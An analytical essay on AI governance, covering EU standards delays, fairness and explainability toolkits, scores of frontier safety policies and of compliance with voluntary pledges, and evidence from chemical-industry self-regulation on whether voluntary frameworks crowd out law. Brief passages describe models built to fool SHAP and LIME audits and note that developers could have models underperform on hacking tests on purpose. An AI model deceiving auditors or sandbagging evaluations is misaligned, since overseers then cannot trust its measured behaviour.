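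The Commission first asked for the standards in May 2023 and wanted them in 2025. When it reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, it found problems with their scope and level of detail. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC decided to let a small group of experts finish the six most delayed drafts, and to let any draft with enough support in its public enquiry skip the usual final vote. Skipping the vote saves time but removes one of the chances a national body has to stop a bad text. By February 2026 the Commission still hadn't cited any standards for the Act.

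The duties for high-risk systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026, and companies would have had to meet them without the standards. The EU postponed the duties through the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The maker of the hospital's hiring tool now has 16 more months, until 2 December 2027. For AI built into products already covered by EU safety rules, such as toys, the duties begin on 2 August 2028.

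Appia has worked to a much faster timetable. Its founders planned to publish detailed specifications in August 2026, two months after the launch. Appia has an easier task, because it builds on other bodies' existing standards, needs agreement mainly among its own members, and doesn't have to satisfy a law. But a hospital that wants evidence about a hiring tool in 2026 can't wait for JTC 21 and may reasonably ask its supplier for whatever free specification exists.

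Speed and free access are most useful for agreeing on names, report formats and who tests which component. Appia could later correct a mistake in any of these without much harm. Deciding how much lower a tool may rank women than men is different, because job applicants bear the consequences and have no seat at Appia. They are only weakly represented on the European committee, but the law requires the standards bodies there to encourage groups representing workers and consumers to take part.

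Appia may eventually seek official status for its specifications. The branch of the Linux Foundation that hosts it can submit finished specifications to ISO and IEC, whose national members vote on them. SPDX, a Linux Foundation format for listing software components, became an international standard this way in 2021. National bodies would vote on criteria that Appia's members had already written, much as they did with Microsoft's Office Open XML. To have legal effect under the AI Act, the criteria would also have to become a European standard and pass the Commission's review, which ISO/IEC 42001 did not.

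## Do AI systems become safer where these frameworks are used?

A framework makes an AI system safer only if it measures something that matters, people use it properly, and someone fixes the problems it reveals. A hospital could collect all the evidence that Appia's specifications require and still reject good nurses because of a flaw in its hiring tool. Researchers have studied the measurements and the people who use them in some detail, but have rarely checked whether harm fell. The best evidence on harm comes from the chemical industry, which created a similar voluntary programme in 1989.

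### Criticised measures in government tools

The British government's figure that 38% of AI governance tools include potentially harmful metrics comes from *Risky Analysis* (Kaye and Dixon, 2023), a review by the World Privacy Forum, a nonprofit research group. Kaye and Dixon examined 18 tools in depth, nearly all from governments and international organisations. They looked for three methods that scholars had criticised: the explanation methods SHAP and LIME, and the four-fifths rule, an American test for discrimination in hiring. Seven of the 18 mentioned, recommended or included at least one of these methods.

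The sample is small, and a mention was enough to count. The US Government Accountability Office's framework is among the seven because it names IBM's AI Fairness 360 as an example of guidance an agency might consider. Another of the seven, from Singapore's financial regulator, came with an earlier document warning that SHAP and LIME may themselves introduce bias. So the review doesn't show that 38% of tools give wrong answers.

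It is better evidence of how methods spread. Only one of the 18 tools named the four-fifths rule, but several pointed to free software that contains it. AI Fairness 360 appeared in four of the seven criticised tools, including Singapore's AI Verify. Officials who build on a free library may not know where its metrics came from. VentureBeat noted that companies such as Microsoft, IBM and Google had developed or distributed some of the criticised methods while also building many of the AI systems being measured.

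SHAP and LIME can be fooled because they work by altering a model's inputs and observing how its answer changes. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues built models that discriminated by race when judging real people but gave innocuous answers on the artificial cases these methods create. The explanations often pointed to a harmless input. A developer would have to build such a model deliberately, so an honest team can still learn from SHAP, but an auditor can't accept a SHAP chart as proof that a model doesn't discriminate.

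### The four-fifths rule

Under US hiring guidelines issued in 1978, if an employer selects people from one group at less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate, federal agencies generally treat that as evidence of discrimination. The rule is easy to code, which helps explain why programmers have put it into fairness software.

Suppose the hospital's tool shortlists 50% of the men who apply and 41% of the women. The ratio is 41 divided by 50, or 0.82, so the tool passes. But if 10,000 men and 10,000 women apply, the tool shortlists 5,000 men and 4,100 women, and chance would almost never produce a gap that large among so many applicants.

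An employer can also fail the rule by chance. A clinic that chooses five of ten men and three of ten women has a ratio of 0.6. If it had chosen the eight people at random, the gap between men and women would have been at least that wide about 65% of the time.

A tool can also look fair on race and on sex separately but not on the two combined. Suppose it selects 60 of 100 Black men, 40 of 100 Black women, 40 of 100 white men and 60 of 100 white women. Black and white applicants both have a selection rate of 50%, as do men and women, so the tool gets a perfect ratio on race and on sex. But it selects Black women only two-thirds as often as Black men. Researchers call this *fairness gerrymandering*, and it is why Mitchell and colleagues wanted model cards to report results for combinations of groups.

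The guidelines warn that differences too small to fail the 80% rule can still count as discrimination. In June 2023 the head of the agency that enforces American employment law described the rule as only "a check" that investigators use at the start. An engineer who sees a passing score of 0.82 may not know this. Kaye and Dixon also found software applying the rule outside American hiring, where the 80% threshold has no legal basis.

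IBM's toolkit calculates the ratio correctly and offers many other measures, but the user still has to choose a measure and decide what result is acceptable. Chile's guidance for public agencies sensibly tells the agency buying an AI system, not the seller, to decide which fairness metrics suit the purpose. No metric can settle how to weigh discriminatory effects against a supplier's price, and the World Privacy Forum later found that Chilean officials still had questions about this.

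### What people do with the tools

Practitioners can make a good measure useless by misusing a tool, as some in Deng and colleagues' review did by picking only the flattering metrics. *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (2022), an earlier study by Wesley Deng and co-authors, examined the problem more closely by asking practitioners to think aloud while using the toolkits. The participants needed more help adapting the tools to their own products and discussing the results with colleagues.

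For *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?*, Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues (2023) asked 30 practitioners to develop a model and compared how they worked with and without a toolkit. The toolkits could draw attention to unfair results, but they could also encourage people to consider only the harms the software measured. A toolkit can't detect, for example, that a decision shouldn't have been automated at all.

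Tools for explaining models have a similar problem. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur and colleagues (2020) watched data scientists use such tools and then surveyed 197 data scientists. Few could accurately describe what the charts showed, and many trusted the tools too much. A team that misreads a chart may be worse off than a team without one, because it stops looking for problems in the model.

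Checklists avoid the mathematics, but they can be hard to understand. For *A Toolkit for Compliance, a Toolkit for Justice* (Hollanek, Vignali and colleagues, 2025), university researchers worked with developers at an Italian AI company. In the developers' experience, compliance experts write many checklists in language that other departments can't follow, so teams skip or underrate important decisions. The researchers and developers built a free toolkit for the EU's AI Act, mainly for small and medium-sized developers, which guides teams through discussions instead of giving them boxes to tick.

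Few people have tested whether these tools work. *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (Berman, Goyal and Madaio, 2024) analysed 37 publications that discussed such tests. Most focused on whether people found the tool usable, and few on whether it changed the AI system. A usable toolkit could still have no effect on any product.

In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) tried to improve on existing frameworks with a free one that includes interview questions, a rubric and a report template. They applied it to a private company's program for labelling documents and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, and found specific problems in both. They then interviewed six experts. But they didn't try to show that a better process leads to better results, which they say would take long-term studies across many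 fields.

### Where measurement has helped

The strongest example of measurement improving AI comes from outsiders. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three companies' software for identifying a person's sex from a photograph and published the results under the companies' names. Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test some months later for *Actionable Auditing*. These are the error rates for darker-skinned women:

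| Company | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |

Raji and Buolamwini also tested Amazon's software, which the first study had left out, and it was wrong about 31% of darker-skinned women. Amazon could have made the same improvements as the three companies in the first study, so the comparison suggests that publicity led those companies to act. It isn't proof, because they may have tuned their software to this kind of photograph. More accurate software can also be easier to use for surveillance, so fewer errors don't always mean less harm.

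Google's model card template recommends the same kind of breakdown, but there the developer decides whether to publish the bad numbers.

Free tools make such checks cheaper. Kim and colleagues argue that many organisations lack the money or staff to design their own assurance framework, which seems right. A small lender can install Fairlearn in an afternoon and compare its approval rates for men and women, although deciding what to do about a gap will take longer. Common categories also help an engineer, a lawyer and a supplier discuss the same risk. These benefits are real even if nobody has measured them, but they come from having any tool, so they aren't evidence that a company's tool is better than a public body's.

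### Scoring the safety policies

The most detailed scores come from *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies risk management. They scored 12 companies' policies from 0 to 100% on each of 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A promise that a company "will" do something scored higher than a statement that it "may consider" it.

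Anthropic scored highest with 34%, ahead of OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, scored lowest with 8%. The median was 18%. But a company that copied its competitors' best provision on every subject would have scored 54%, so much of the gap isn't due to missing knowledge. Seven of the 12 said nothing useful about internal audits, and all scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept.

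The scores are low partly because the comparison is demanding. Nuclear operators have had decades to develop their practices, and Stelling and colleagues describe their criteria as aspirational. A more serious limit is that they checked only whether a policy contained a commitment, not whether the commitment was any good. A company that set its danger threshold too high to catch a dangerous model would still get credit for having one. SaferAI disclosed that it had helped write the policy of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

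Other raters rank the companies differently. Stelling and colleagues, who assessed only the companies' policies, gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. AI Lab Watch, a website that also covers research and other practices, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Meta's more explicit commitments about studying threats helped it in the policy-only assessment. A buyer can't tell from either score which company is safer.

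### Did companies do what they promised?

A policy can score well and have no effect if the company ignores it. Stelling and colleagues cite xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card although its policy promised to share test results. xAI's draft policy had also contained specific danger thresholds, which Grok 4 exceeded on cybersecurity tests. The final policy, published a month after the model, left the thresholds out. Six companies that signed the Seoul commitments, including Mistral, had published no framework.

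In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on an earlier set of eight pledges, made from 2023 onwards. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over half. Companies did worst on protecting their model weights from theft, where 11 of the 16 scored zero.

For that last result, the researchers could score only what companies had made public, and a company may have good reasons not to describe its security. A zero could therefore mean that a company has poor protection or that it hasn't disclosed the protection it has. Most scores in this field have the same limitation.

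Companies also change their promises. The Future of Life Institute says that by July 2026, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had joined Anthropic in weakening or dropping pledges to pause development, in some cases arguing that competitors might not pause. The institute's reviewers thought this had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". A rater who checked a company's conduct only against the current text of its framework would miss the change.

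The institute's index also allows a rough comparison between policies and results. Its reviewers graded each company's safety framework separately from its "current harms", which cover performance on safety tests, privacy, serious incidents and military use, among other things:

| Company | Safety framework | Current harms |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C |
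| Meta | C- | D- |
| xAI | D | F |
| Z.ai | D- | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | C- |
| DeepSeek | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | F |

The three companies with the best frameworks also have the best grades for harm, but the pattern does not hold among the other companies. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have not published a full framework, yet they got better grades for harm than Meta and xAI, which have each published one.

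Even the pattern among the top-graded companies doesn't show that frameworks make AI systems safer. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have the money for both long policies and large safety teams, and a reviewer who admires a company's policy may judge its record more kindly. The institute gives reviewers no fixed weights and can't verify what companies report. eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) adds that the grades don't certify how safely any model performs in use.

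Tests of how models behave come closer to measuring harm. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) describes a tracker that found large differences in how safely leading models act as agents, with open-weight models doing worst. But anyone can download those models and remove their safeguards, so a gap between open and closed models wouldn't show how much a published policy contributes to safety.

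### Responsible Care

The chemical industry's harms are much better documented. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. Its main trade association responded with Responsible Care, which every member had to adopt. The programme had ten principles and more than 100 management practices covering pollution, accidents, transport and relations with neighbours.

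Like the AI companies' safety policies, it let each firm set its own targets and assess its own progress, with no outside check required. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but not any particular amount. The association had not expelled anyone for failing to comply, and one of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

American factories have to report their releases of toxic chemicals to the government. King and Lenox used these reports in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* to study 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with those expected for its size and type of product, so that large plants would not look worse just for being large.

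Dirtier firms were more likely to join than cleaner ones of the same kind. Members then improved more slowly than non-members. The industry's emissions fell by nearly half over the period. Improvement sped up after the programme began, but only among non-members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn attention to those firms.

The evidence that members did worse is weaker than the evidence that they did no better. When King and Lenox compared each firm with its own record, the difference was no longer statistically significant. But most members had joined at the start, so few firms had been both members and non-members during the programme. Members may also have reported emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier.

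Firms choose whether to join the programme. If firms expecting trouble sign up, a simple comparison of members with non-members will make the programme look responsible for problems it didn't cause. To address this, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, used instrumental variables, in this case outside pressures that push a firm to join but don't otherwise affect a plant's pollution. Their data covered 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001. They found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted emissions by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme, while emissions across the sample were falling by about 4% a year.

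The same two economists got a very different result for accidents. Their study of 2,963 plants over the same years, *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), found that membership reduced accidents by about three per 100 plants a year, or nearly 70%.

Both results could be right, because an explosion destroys the firm's own equipment and injures its own staff, while other people breathe most of the pollution. A firm therefore gains from learning to prevent accidents even if nobody is watching, but gains much less from cutting emissions its customers never see, especially if membership already makes it look responsible. The studies didn't test this explanation, but it fits King and Lenox's argument that shared codes can spread practices that also benefit the firms.

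If the same holds for AI, free frameworks should help most with failures that hurt the company using them. A bank has a strong reason to run Promptfoo or garak to find out whether its chatbot leaks account details, but less reason to look for bias against loan applicants who will never learn why it rejected them. A developer's commercial incentive to prevent a catastrophe is somewhere in between, because the company would bear some of the damage, but only a small part.

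The industry's trade association argued that self-regulation through Responsible Care would let firms cut pollution more cheaply than government rules would, according to Lenox (2004), *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*. The evidence suggests that the programme cut accidents rather than pollution, which weakens that argument. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* reports that the programme began to require independent certification in 2005. The studies of its effects cover the earlier version, which more closely resembles a safety policy that a developer writes and checks itself.

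### When self-regulation works

King and Lenox concluded that voluntary programmes probably need sanctions from "informed outsiders", people with no stake in the industry who can find out what firms are doing. They contrast the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an American industry body whose programme Joseph Rees credited with reducing the risk of accidents. The institute twice gave the government regulator its assessment of a member, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. Nuclear operators also faced less commercial competition than chemical firms, so they lost less by being careful.

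In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) examined when companies keep promises to police themselves. They studied American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003, including some that had made such a promise. Facilities were more likely to keep the promise if regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were less likely to keep it if they had made it under an explicit threat of punishment or had a poor record of compliance.

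Those findings support frequent inspection, but not forcing a company to make a voluntary promise. They also suggest that self-regulation works worst for the firms that most need to improve. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can add to ordinary enforcement but can't replace it.

AI developers meet one of these conditions better than the other. Most of them published their frameworks without an explicit threat of punishment, but nobody inspects them as regularly as regulators inspect factories. Outsiders can test a released model, as Raji and Buolamwini did, but they need the company's permission to check how well it guards the weights.

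Researchers also lack a register of AI harms like the one for toxic chemicals. California requires the largest developers to report critical safety incidents, but from 2027 it will publish only anonymous, combined figures, so nobody outside the government will be able to use them to compare companies with strong frameworks to those with weak ones.

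## Do free frameworks crowd out stronger rules?

A voluntary measure crowds out a binding rule when it makes the rule less likely or weaker. Short and Toffel found that companies keep voluntary promises better when regulators watch them closely, so a free framework that persuades legislators not to appoint regulators would weaken companies' compliance with the framework as well as the law. Economists have worked out when crowding out should happen and whom it hurts. A voluntary measure can also make a binding rule more likely, because a rule is easier to pass once companies have shown that they can work under it.

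### Why campaigners would stop

Winning a law takes money and effort. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) argue in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* that companies can use this to keep consumers out of politics. If companies improve their conduct voluntarily, a law would add less, and at some point it is no longer worth it for consumers to fight for one.

In an invented example, an industry does 100 units of harm. Campaigners could win a law that cuts the harm to 40, but the campaign would cost them 30. Because the law would spare them 60 in harm, they would go ahead, and end up bearing 40 in harm and 30 in costs, or 70 in total.

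The companies anticipate this and adopt a voluntary standard that cuts the harm to 70. The law would now save the campaigners only 30, which is what the campaign costs, so they stop campaigning. They bear 70 in harm and pay nothing, which leaves them as well off as if they had fought and won. If the law would have cost the companies 50 and the standard costs them 15, the companies are 35 better off. Maxwell and colleagues conclude that this kind of self-regulation makes nobody worse off, once you count the cost of politics.

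The companies have to bring the harm down to 40 plus whatever a campaign would cost. If that cost fell to 10, they would have to cut the harm to 50. If it were 60 or more, nobody would campaign, and the companies would have no political reason to reduce the harm. A strong voluntary standard is therefore a sign that somebody could have campaigned for a law.

American data on toxic chemicals support this part of the theory, that companies restrain themselves to avoid laws. Maxwell and colleagues used membership of conservation groups to measure the threat of regulation, and found that companies cut their toxic releases when the threat grew. The data are weaker evidence that this restraint prevents laws, since a state with fewer releases may also have had less need for a new law.

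### Who bears the harm that remains

The comforting conclusion depends on the campaigners being the people the industry harms. If an advocacy group pays the 30 and job applicants are harmed, the voluntary standard saves the group 30 and leaves the applicants 30 worse off. The total is the same, but the group can't pass its savings on to the applicants.

The total of harm and campaign costs can also rise. Suppose the campaigners speak for only three-quarters of the people affected, perhaps because the rest don't know that software rejected them. The law would save the campaigners' members 45, and the campaign still costs 30. To stop it, the companies need only cut the harm to 80, because the law would then save the members just 30. The members lose 60 whether they fight or not. Everyone else affected bears 20 instead of 10. The total is 80, compared with 70 under the law.

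AI looks more like this second case. Few rejected loan applicants belong to a group that campaigns on algorithms, and a catastrophe would hurt millions of people who have never thought about the subject. A handful of nonprofits with small budgets do most of the campaigning. On this theory, the companies don't have to offer them much.

Campaigners also have to know how much harm the standard prevents. If they think it has cut the harm to 70 when it is really 90, they will stop campaigning, although a law would have been worth 50 to them. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme shows how this could happen. Membership looked reassuring, but members cut pollution no faster than other firms.

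Finally, the standard has to last. A developer can rewrite a safety policy whenever it likes, whereas a factory is unlikely to remove a filter it has already installed. Campaigners could in principle start again if the harm went back up, but their supporters may have moved on by then. If restarting costs 50 instead of 30, the companies can let the harm rise to 90 before another campaign is worthwhile.

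*Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017) presents a model in which the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but causes delays, because a regulator has a reason to wait and see what companies will do. AI changes so quickly that a two-year delay could matter more than a somewhat weaker rule.

### What voluntary measures do to support for a law

In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2018), Malhotra, Monin and Tomz tested whether people really lose interest in stronger rules. They ran experiments with voters, activists and government officials, three groups that press for environmental rules. The Audubon Society, which protects birds, helped them reach the activists. Participants considered industries in which companies had voluntarily adopted fairly modest environmental measures, including limits on neonicotinoids, insecticides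 that harm bees.

These measures made all three groups less keen on drastic government regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part. The effect on officials matters most for AI, because they write the rules.

Later researchers found much less crowding out. Kim, Macey and Underhill (2023), in *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?*, ran two experiments with more than 2,800 people chosen to represent the American population. In one, some participants read about Coca-Cola's real pledges on plastic waste, and some also learned whether the company supported or opposed a bill requiring deposits on bottles. The pledges made Coca-Cola look more moral and more credible, but they had no statistically significant effect on support for the bill and didn't make the company any better at persuading people for or against it.

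The other experiment was designed to make crowding out as likely as possible. It returned to neonicotinoids, on which few people have firm opinions, and used Walmart's actual policy and an endorsement from the environmental group Friends of the Earth. Support for regulation rose by about 3 points out of 100, roughly a seventh of a standard deviation, which is too small to matter much in politics. Participants were more likely to think that Walmart wouldn't oppose a law, which was associated with more support for one. They were also more likely to think that somebody was already fixing the problem, which was associated with less support. These two associations nearly cancelled out.

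Kim, Macey and Underhill also repeated the earlier experiment in which a whole industry acts. They found no effect on support for regulation across all participants, but a drop of less than 2 points among those who had correctly absorbed the information.

The newer study is more convincing about the general public, because it was larger and used real companies' pledges. But it didn't test activists or officials, and its researchers acknowledge that voluntary efforts might still help companies when they lobby regulators directly. A bill on frontier AI usually depends on a few dozen legislators, their staff and a governor, so we could infer little about its chances from a two-point change in public opinion.

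### When a free framework helps a law

The Walmart experiment suggests the opposite. A company that already follows a practice has less reason to fight a law requiring it, and legislators can point to the practice when someone says it can't be done.

In the same example, a law would still save 30 after the voluntary standard has cut the harm to 70. If the standard has also made campaigning easier, so that a campaign costs 20 instead of 30, the campaigners will go ahead after all. They end up with 40 in harm and 20 in costs, which is 10 better than if the companies had done nothing. So a free framework can reduce both the benefit of a law and the cost of winning one, and campaigners will still seek the law if the remaining benefit exceeds the remaining cost.

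Legislators may also write the voluntary standard into law. Such a law is easy to pass because few companies object. It keeps the harm at 70 by stopping companies from slipping back, but doesn't reduce it further. The law could then become a step towards a stricter one, or it could take up the attention that a stricter one would have needed. Which of these happens may differ from place to place.

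### The White House pledges of 2023

In May 2023 Sam Altman told a Senate committee that a new federal agency should license powerful AI models. Two months later seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, accepted eight pledges at the White House, such as testing models before release and sharing information about risks. Nine more companies joined later. The companies said they intended to keep the pledges until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force.

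Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley formally proposed licensing, the stronger option, that September, but Congress didn't adopt it. Anyone who blames the pledges for that has to explain why Congress would otherwise have acted. It had failed for years to pass a general privacy law, and many critics disliked licensing because they expected it to shut out small developers and favour the companies that had asked for it.

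The pledges didn't stop the executive branch from making rules either. About three months after they were announced, in October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order requiring developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government, which made part of a pledge mandatory. The White House had said in July that it was already preparing an order, so the pledges probably did more to make the order easier to write than to cause it.

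President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, after less than 15 months. The pledges were not revoked, but Wang and colleagues found that companies kept only about half of them on average. Neither the order nor the pledges gave the public much lasting protection, and the case offers little support for crowding out.

### California's two bills

California's SB 1047 is a harder case. It would have required outside audits and banned dangerous releases, but it failed, and the weaker SB 53 took its place.

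Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, defended the first, SB 1047, by saying that it only asked the largest developers to do the safety testing they had already committed to. This feasibility argument failed to win over most of the companies. OpenAI and Google had published safety frameworks by then and still opposed the bill. OpenAI said that rules for frontier models should come from the federal government. Anthropic asked for changes, got some of them, and then concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

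A company might promise something but oppose a law requiring it because it can revise its own promise and decide for itself whether it has kept it. Under SB 1047, a court could have decided whether the company had complied.

Governor Newsom's main complaint in his veto message was that the bill covered models according to their size and cost, so it could miss smaller models in dangerous uses and give the public a false sense of security. He didn't rely on the companies' frameworks. His objection and the industry's lobbying explain the veto without assuming that the frameworks crowded out the bill.

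The frameworks may have had more influence on the legislature's next attempt, which had to be something that Newsom would sign and that the companies would not fight as hard. Requiring a document that the companies already published was an obvious choice. The duties the legislature dropped were mostly ones that no company had volunteered for, such as liability for releasing an unreasonably dangerous model. New York's bill lost similar parts before Governor Hochul signed it. Free frameworks seem to have made a law more likely in both states, and may have made it easier to settle for a weak one.

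The evidence shows only that free frameworks may crowd out stronger rules. To establish that they do, we would need to know what California would have passed in 2025 if no developer had published a framework, and it could well have passed nothing. Legislators also appear able, at least sometimes, to go beyond what companies volunteer. Illinois required annual outside audits, though narrow ones, a year after California dropped them.

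### Overriding the states

Federal pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state laws on the same matter, could stop that kind of progress between states. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws as part of a budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. That December President Trump signed an executive order creating a task force in the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

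Supporters of federal preemption mostly complain about having to follow different laws in different states. R Street's *Coalition Letter Urging Federal Preemption of Certain AI State Laws and Regulations* (2026) asked Congress for a temporary, targeted override of state laws while it developed a lasting national framework. The coalition wanted a "single, predictable standard". A company could object to conflicting rules in this way whether or not it had published a safety policy.

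The link to company frameworks is clearer in OpenAI's June 2026 proposal. According to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), the company suggested a "reverse federalism" in which Congress would write the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law and then pre-empt the states. It also proposed a stronger role for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that evaluates frontier models.

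Some of this would be an improvement. A federal law would cover the whole country instead of three states, and a well-funded federal tester could learn things about a model that no framework discloses. If Congress also copied the Illinois audits, developers would face at least as much scrutiny as they do now.

Here, the stronger rules at risk are the ones states would have passed next. New York's new office could demand more detailed frameworks, and another state could add a duty that earlier state laws left out, as Illinois did. Under pre-emption, anyone who wanted stricter rules would have to get them through Congress. In the invented example, if this raised the cost of a campaign from 30 to 55, companies could let the harm rise from 70 to 95 without provoking one. Pre-emption could therefore weaken companies' voluntary measures as well as state laws, because companies would have less reason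 to fear a campaign for stricter rules.

So far the states' legislators haven't lost interest. In September 2026 the lead sponsors of the three state laws called recent reports of AI agents hacking real companies a "warning shot" and said the question of how to protect the public had become more urgent (New York State Assembly, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, 2026). They had just passed laws based on companies' own frameworks, but they evidently didn't think those laws had settled the question.

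### A testing framework that the public can't read

The federal government has meanwhile produced a voluntary framework of its own. This case is useful because a mandatory version reportedly existed on paper.

In spring 2026 several companies, including Google, Microsoft and xAI, agreed to give the government early access to their most advanced models for national security reviews. These voluntary agreements did not stop calls for compulsory review. The Washington Examiner's *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models* (2026) reports that more than 60 people affiliated with President Trump, among them his former adviser Steve Bannon, urged him to require review before release. A week earlier, Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), had written to the president arguing that the arrival of Claude Mythos, Anthropic's most capable model at the time, made it necessary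 to move from voluntary, developer-led oversight to structured review.

The first draft of the president's order reportedly required a 90-day review. Tech Jacks Solutions, a website that compiled the press reports, wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic had pushed for 14 days, and that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks had lobbied Trump directly before he withdrew the draft. The White House hasn't confirmed any of this. The order Trump signed on 2 June made participation voluntary.

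If the reports are right, lobbying by powerful people weakened the order, and the campaigners kept asking for more until the end. *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon, 2000) describes this situation in environmental policy. Earlier economists had treated voluntary agreements between governments and companies as a low-cost way to avoid the need for regulation. In Lyon's model, governments may instead turn to them as a weak tool when political opposition has already made a stronger one impossible. In that case the voluntary agreement results from the stronger rule's failure, so it can't be the cause.

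The early-access agreements could still have played a part. They gave the president a respectable fallback, and refusing to review models at all might have been harder to defend after Mythos. Nobody outside the White House can say how much this mattered.

Officials finished the framework by the order's deadline in early August. It consists of voluntary tests, done before a model's wide release, that measure how well the model can carry out cyberattacks. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives the official account. The White House then decided not to publish the framework, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details. Staff went over the text with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others on 4 August, according to Forlini (2026).

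Senator Mark Warner and four other Democrats soon criticised the "opaque standards" for judging a model's risk to national security (Office of Sen. Mark R. Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). On 9 September a coalition of 28 organisations, by Rocco's count, asked Trump to release the framework's text (*More Than Two Dozen Organizations Urge White House to Make AI Framework*). The groups came from both the left and the right (Gold, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, 2026). In their letter, which ARI (2026) published, they objected to a confidential process that gives the government priority access to frontier models. The White House still hadn't released the framework a day later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

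One reason to keep parts of such a test secret is that a description of what the government considers dangerous could help an attacker. Secrecy does little to stop developers from training their models to fail the hacking exercises on purpose, because participating developers see the details. Publishing who takes part, what happens when a model does badly and how long a review lasts would not require revealing any exercises.

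Secrecy also removes most of the ways a voluntary framework can lead to a law. California's legislature could cite the companies' safety policies because anyone could read them. States can't copy a test they haven't seen, and outsiders can't show that it is workable or too weak. Secrecy hurts smaller developers too. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the preview largely left out open-source developers, so only the biggest companies know what the government will look for. Those companies get the advantage of fit that Harhoff and colleagues describe without freely revealing anything.

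### Google's FARO

FARO, the industry body Google proposed in 2026, raises the possibility of crowding out more directly than a single company's policy does. Malhotra and colleagues found the largest effect when every company in an industry took part, and an industry body is the obvious way to arrange that. Legislators might find it harder to dismiss a body that included all the leading developers than to dismiss one developer's promises.

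The stronger option would be a public regulator that can test models and stop a release. An industry body can exist alongside one. FINRA, which polices American stockbrokers, is an industry body, but federal law requires nearly every firm that sells securities to the public to join, and the Securities and Exchange Commission has to approve its rules. FINRA can fine members and expel them from the business, whereas a chemical firm that left Responsible Care could keep making chemicals.

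Which of these FARO would resemble depends on whether a developer can stay outside it, whether a public authority can reject its rules, and whether it publishes what it finds. A developer's interest in it can't settle the question. If legislators began citing the proposal as a reason to delay a bill, that would be evidence of crowding out. If they instead passed a law putting a public authority over FARO, Google would have done for AI regulation roughly what J.P. Morgan did for bank capital rules.

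### A binding rule that few employers followed

All these comparisons assume that the stronger rule would have worked. New York City's Local Law 144 shows that it may not.

The law covers software that scores or ranks job applicants. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool in advance. The audit has to compare selection rates by sex, by race and by the two combined, so it would catch bias that separate comparisons miss. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023.

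Pymetrics, which sold hiring software, released a free bias-testing program called audit-AI in 2018, before the city passed this law, and later supported the bill. The company already tested its own products, so the law would cost it little and might burden competitors that didn't. Its voluntary practice helped a binding rule pass, much as the feasibility argument predicts.

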